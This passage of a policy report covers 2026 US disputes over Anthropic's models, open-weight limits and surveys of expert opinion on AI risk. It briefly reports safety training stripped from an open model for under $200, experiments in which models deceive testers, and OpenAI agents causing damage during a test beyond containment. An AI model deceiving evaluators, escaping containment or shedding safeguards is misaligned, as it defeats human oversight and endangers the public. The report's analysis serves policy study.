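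Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Outsiders couldn't check either claim, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. The order's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used this power for chips, but never so broadly.

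On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. It promised to let federal officials test future models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

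Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while locking out Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Losing access to the models also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Still, the episode shows that the US government can restrict a frontier model within hours and without a new law, which is evidence against the claim that it couldn't stop a company from deploying a dangerous one.

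Large developers can accept access checks that they help to write. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Foreign customers and start-ups are less likely to help write the checks or to be on a list of trusted partners.

### Limits on publishing model weights

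Checks on users stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and change it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The developer also can't recall the copies if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

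A government could require safety tests before developers publish a model's weights, impose a delay, or forbid publication above some level of capability. The United States has done none of these. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since restricting such a model would achieve little when people could download one at least as good. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

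People can evade such limits by leaking or stealing weights. In 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. A bigger problem is that American law doesn't bind foreign publishers, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release some of the best open models. A limit in the United States alone would leave those models available to criminals and make American researchers more dependent on them.

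Limiting publication achieves the most when open models are far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models took 5 to 22 months to match closed ones on several tests. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combined many tests. Because the methods differ, the figures don't prove that the gap shrank, and neither covers the models of 2026. Test scores may also make open models look closer than they are, because developers can train for the tests.

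A model's safety depends on how much extra harm it makes possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare an open model with what people could already do using a search engine or existing software. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released, and in biology it did only slightly better than other open models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that result, but it would be sensible for a law to require this kind of test.

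Developers may also be able to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model lost little general ability and resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject afterwards. It could still use dangerous information supplied in its input.

Meta, start-up investors and many academics have opposed restrictions on open models, while some safety researchers have supported them. Huang defended open models in his statement to the Senate, saying that they help researchers examine AI and make it safer. His company, Nvidia, also sells chips to the people who run these models. The coalition behind the chip bills would probably split over a limit on open weights, because politicians who want to beat China may not want Chinese companies to supply the world's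 open models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its contract dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic was trying to restrict its own government. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Anthropic challenged both decisions.

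| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No, according to two of three judges |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won, and the court permanently blocked the label | Anthropic lost, and the label remains in force |

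Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference between the definitions, which illustrates the problem of deciding who is a bad actor. If the law requires a hostile motive, Anthropic doesn't qualify, but if it requires only the ability to interfere with a system the military depends on, almost any supplier that limits the use of its product might.

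The San Francisco court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court concluded that the other label resulted from the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department had skipped legally required steps before applying the label, but the court held that this did not change the outcome. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required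 malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the court yet to rule, Morse predicted that it would rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Meanwhile, the department can still make contractors remove Anthropic's products from their defence work.

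The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect a president and Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, also made the practical complaint on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused.

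But the department could have addressed both complaints by buying from another company. Instead, it also made its contractors drop Anthropic, which warns other suppliers not to ask for similar terms. The same article reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. The ruling's effects may also outlast this dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

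### Whether the state is the trustworthy party

If officials decide who may use the strongest AI, they will presumably approve themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar listed exclusive access to powerful systems as one of the main things that could help a leader seize power. Restrictions on bad actors deliberately create that kind of access. Lutnick's list of trusted partners in June was a small, temporary example, and he alone decided when the safeguards were good enough for the partners on it.

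No leader has yet used advanced AI to take over a country, so the research on coups is mostly reasoning about what could happen. There is better evidence that AI can help a government stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Places that had bought more of it then had fewer protests in conditions that usually produce them. An American president could buy similar technology, though he also faces courts, elections and a freer press.

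Someone still has to keep dangerous models away from terrorist groups like Aum Shinrikyo, and only governments have the police and intelligence agencies to do it. The practical answer is to give governments narrower powers. A law could make officials state their evidence to a judge, let the people they exclude appeal, and end each restriction after a fixed time. It could also apply the same rules to the government's own use of AI. The June order had none of these protections. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would leave out the last one, because it exempts lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

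### How much time an imperfect restriction buys

Supporters of restrictions can accept that people will get round them and reply that a leaky barrier still buys time. This is a good reply for chips, because the quantity matters. Suppose that the combined effect of more chips and better methods quadruples a country's effective computing power every year. If Grunewald is right, cutting off smuggled and remotely accessed chips would reduce China's AI computing power by almost half. That would set China back about six months, since a country whose computing power quadruples in a year doubles it in half that time. If new rules stopped only half of that supply, the setback would be about two and a half months. (The growth rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that China couldn't replace the missing chips with its own.)

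The reply is weaker for model weights, because a terrorist group needs only one copy. Suppose that 20 groups want a dangerous model and that restrictions stop each of them with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one gets it is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

if they succeed or fail independently. The restriction would still be worth having if most groups that got the model would fail to use it properly, as Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax. But it can't keep the model out of everyone's hands for long. Once somebody publishes an equally capable open model, restricting the closed one achieves very little. On Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, that would happen after about three months.

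Three months can be valuable if defenders use them. Bove notes that Anthropic gave Mythos to selected users before it released Fable, a version with more safeguards, for general use. Those users had a chance to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and the fixes would still protect them after criminals had similar tools. Preparing for a new disease takes longer, since a country may need years to build vaccine factories and set up screening of orders for dangerous DNA.

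Extra months ahead of China would also let American companies test their models for longer without falling behind, but none of the three chip bills requires them to. With Trump promising not to slow them down, the companies may use the time to build more powerful models instead.

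## How technical and policy specialists differ in their views of AI risk

Specialists disagree about whether it would be dangerous for American companies to use their lead to build more powerful models. There is little evidence for either of two explanations given for this disagreement, and several prominent people fit neither. People often say that engineers are alarmed because they understand AI, while policy specialists are calm because they don't. Others say that policy specialists are calm because they understand institutions.

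### Who belongs to each group

Technical specialists build, train, test or research AI systems. Policy specialists analyse, write or carry out the rules for AI, usually in government agencies, think tanks, legislative offices or companies' policy teams. Most elected legislators are neither, because they have to vote on everything from farm subsidies to defence, but they take advice from both.

Many people are both technical and policy specialists. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, has a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu of the AI Kill Switch Act studied computer science. Geoffrey Irving did research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, a mostly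 technical subject, and 155 in failures of governance, so at least 46 claimed both.

### Four different disagreements

People may disagree about an AI law because they differ on how likely harm is, which harm matters most, what evidence is good enough, or what institutions can do.

Suppose an engineer and a former regulator both think the next generation of models has a 10% chance of causing a disaster (the numbers here are invented). The engineer expects a licensing agency to reduce this to 5%. The regulator has seen companies capture agencies and expects no reduction at all. They will disagree about whether to create the agency even though they agree about the danger. If the engineer is thinking of human extinction and the regulator of election fraud, even their agreement on 10% means little, because they are estimating the chances of different events.

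Technical and policy specialists may also want different kinds of evidence of risk. An engineer might be convinced by an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, while an official who must defend a decision in court might wait for a real incident. But some engineers consider such experiments too artificial to prove much, and some officials, such as drug regulators, are used to acting before anyone is hurt.

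Forecasts often mix up the danger with what institutions will do about it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Most forecasts don't state such a condition. A reader who commented on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists probably assume governments will restrain the technology. For example, someone might expect a 20% chance of disaster without regulation and 2% with it, and think regulation 80% likely. That person's forecast would be

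0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

A critic who quoted the 5.6% as a reason not to regulate would have misunderstood it.

### Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

The best comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collected forecasts about AI from 339 experts. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons of the groups' forecasts about the speed of AI progress and adoption, and only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 such differences if the groups held identical views, so there is little sign that computer scientists and policy specialists disagree about how fast AI will advance and be adopted.

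Each group was small, so the test could easily have missed modest differences. It also covered topics such as self-driving cars, mathematics and electricity use, rather than catastrophe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which compares economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public, has the same limitation. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official projections.

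The groups can agree and still be wrong. The median expert on the 2025 panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

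The institute asked experts on the panel what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the chance they gave to rapid progress by 2030. That widely quoted figure is ambiguous, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

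No published survey seems to have compared technical and policy specialists' estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the data for such a comparison may exist. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked experts and forecasters in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Breaking down their answers by profession would provide better evidence than comparing separate surveys.

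### What AI researchers say about catastrophe

The largest surveys of technical specialists come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016. It published the latest in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack. Respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

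The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is a little too strong, because someone who gives even a 1% chance of human extinction has a reason to want precautions. But the estimates do vary too widely to support general claims about what AI researchers think of extinction risk.

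The sample may not represent the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those invited by mistake. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarised the previous round, suspected that unworried researchers hadn't bothered to reply. Suppose that only 20% of the people who didn't answer would have given a risk of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who did. The share among everyone invited would then be

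0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 23%

The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias in the earlier round by paying participants and telling them little about the questions in advance. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less in those journals and conferences.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than the forecaster's profession seems to. AI researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2098. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI, assuming it arrives this century. They were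 judging AI against top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because the questions differed, the 2042 and 2050 dates don't show that AI researchers expect faster progress than a mixed panel does.

The same problem affects estimates of harm.

| Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no end date | Median of 10% |
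| Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| 272 experts on AI risk, late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI as a major risk to humanity within five years | 64% found it very or somewhat plausible |

The 21.5% figure covers much milder outcomes than the 3%. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed. The last row comes from an online survey by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the most advanced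 AI, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The survey had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence about the field.

Asking language models does not settle the matter. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them and got answers of around 10%, but the models had probably learned that number from published surveys.

### Which harms matter most

Specialists who think AI is dangerous often worry about different dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts named their top three concerns. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern, while 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. The experts had been through three rounds in which they saw each other's reasoning and could revise their answers, so unfamiliarity with the other arguments doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

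The study had too few people from some professions to compare them well. Among the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier companies, so one civil servant with unusual views could noticeably change the government average.

When asked what institutions could achieve, the experts said they expected cost-effective precautions to reduce every risk. Even with these precautions, they gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

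AI experts as a whole are less worried about AI than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults in the United States. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 400 registered voters rated 18 AI risks as more likely and more serious than 120 AI experts did, and the voters preferred slower development.

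Pew's experts were optimistic about AI, but more than half still worried that the government would do too little to regulate it. About the same share of the public had this worry.

### What officials and legislators say

There are far fewer surveys of policymakers, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) points out. It surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to bring some benefits. Most supported government oversight, but many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These officials run towns and counties, so their answers are weak evidence of how Congress or a federal agency judges frontier AI.

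Legislators show similar uncertainty. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered a six-question poll. Most of them used AI in their work, but they were unsure how to regulate it or which level of government should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine whether AI was becoming a partisan issue. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, and those who answer surveys about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest.

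None of these surveys asked legislators for a probability of extinction in the wording AI Impacts used. The difference between a researcher's 10% estimate and an official's worries about misinformation therefore reflects the questions they were asked at least as much as their beliefs.

Officials and researchers define "AI" differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) compares surveys of AI researchers with the definitions in policy documents. Researchers preferred to define AI by a system's technical function, while policymakers tended to compare it with human thought or behaviour. A law based on that comparison could overlook a harmful system that doesn't seem very human, such as software that ranks job applicants.

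### Explanations for the disagreement

Specialists' training explains little of their disagreement about AI risk. AI researchers with similar degrees gave probabilities ranging from near zero to near certainty on the extinction question. On questions about AI progress, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic gap between computer scientists and policy specialists. Some people in each group expect rapid change, while others don't.

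Knowing more about AI safety may make people more worried. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, from safety researchers to engineers in industry, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He found that the experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such ideas.

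This could mean that the arguments are persuasive, or that people who already worry about AI read more about safety. A better test would be to teach these ideas to a random half of a group of sceptics and see whether their estimates changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar study without random assignment. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned side, all specialists in the subject, gave a 20% chance that an AI catastrophe would end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with good records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussing each other's arguments, neither side had moved far towards the other, so ignorance of the arguments wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

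Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Part of their dispute was therefore about when harm would occur and how severe it would be, which tends to be missed when the debate is described as one between "doomers" and "sceptics".

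Knowing institutions well could make a former official calmer, because hospitals and banks adopt software slowly, or more alarmed, because agencies respond slowly to danger. Technical specialists disagree about institutions too. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem alone, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much competition traps them and could simply stop on their own. He also considers the danger large, putting the chance of extinction at about half.

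Employers' interests probably affect some experts' opinions. In Pew's survey, 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. But people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of what she said because the company paid her.

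It's less clear whether self-interest would raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. A company might play down the danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product sound powerful. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who kept his job there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon's alarm after leaving suggests that such warnings aren't only marketing, but people who resign in protest are the ones most likely to have been alarmed already.

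Self-selection better explains much of the contrast that the public sees. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and journalists are more likely to interview a safety researcher with a frightening estimate. The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies and had released 12 by the time SMARTmania described them. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety staff and people with something to say were over-represented. Their warnings are useful evidence of what some insiders believe, but they can't establish what most engineers believe. The views of a pause campaign's staff are similarly limited as evidence of what most policy specialists believe.

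### Calm engineers and alarmed policy people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting AI to transform the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products, and both from the slower process of changing organisations to take advantage of it. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. A model could pass every medical exam and still have little effect on hospitals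 until somebody settled who was liable for its errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power. People decide what a system can access and can limit its power with audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security. They therefore prefer policies that help society withstand attacks and accidents over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave everyone more exposed when the restrictions failed.

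Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, on which Narayanan worked, also argued that change will be slow. One compared the economy to world shipping, where much more traffic would make the Suez Canal a far costlier bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns AI's effects on society, which may lag far behind its test scores, so rapid progress on FrontierMath doesn't refute it.

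The Hugging Face attack is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to account for, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, when no hospital, bank or government had adopted them. Institutions' slowness to adopt AI protects people from harms that depend on widespread use, but not from an accident that starts in the developer's laboratory and reaches the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had failed to contain the agents, and that they recommend better security. The main disagreement is then over whether such security would still work against much more capable systems, and an engineer or a policy specialist could take either side.

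On the policy side, people's views vary too widely to be predicted from their field. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied philosophy and worked on governance at OpenAI, says that superintelligence would have almost godlike power, that probably nobody would control it, and that it must not be developed. MIRI's governance researchers wrote a treaty to stop its development. Sanders and Casar, who are not engineers, want a pause and a permanent ban. Leicht takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but opposes a pause because of what he expects politicians to do with the idea.

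### How each group would judge a compute threshold

Professional habits matter more when people design a rule. Suppose Congress is considering a law that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | Technical specialist | Policy specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Would check | Whether training computation predicts dangerous abilities, which operations count, and how a developer could stay below the line | Who reports the number and who verifies it, which companies the line covers, and who can move it |
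| Might miss | That a more accurate measure could be too slow or too subjective for an agency to apply | That the same line will cover different dangers as training methods improve |

The technical specialist would see that the law's computation threshold goes out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 0.8 × 10^26 next year and fall below the threshold. A developer could also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the same abilities with far fewer operations. Legislators would have to decide whether the computation used to produce those answers counts. California's SB 53 deals with a related gap by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

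One technical solution is to halve the threshold every year, which would bring it to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The policy specialist would ask who else the law covered by then. If five companies train models above today's threshold and 60 developers would be above the lower one (also invented numbers), a bill with five likely opponents would gain dozens more, including universities and start-ups, which are popular with legislators. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which reassures small developers that the law won't expand to include them.

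Policy specialists have a good reason to favor a threshold based on training computation, even though it is a crude measure, because an inspector can check a company's estimate against chip records and electricity bills. If the law covered any model "capable of serious harm", a company could argue for months about what that meant, and an official could use the phrase against a company the president disliked. Technical specialists may see only that this wording describes the danger better than a computation threshold does.

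Specialists have not divided neatly by profession over compute thresholds. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between computation and risk keeps changing. Lennart Heim, who trained as an engineer, and Leonie Koessler, a lawyer, defended their limited use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They proposed using computation as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what precautions a developer must take.

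Under their version, a harmless model above the threshold would only have to go through some tests, but a dangerous model below it would still escape them. Biden's 2023 order partly addressed this with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Setting that lower threshold required someone who knew that a small specialised model could be dangerous and someone who could define "biological" in a way that a company's lawyers couldn't easily avoid.
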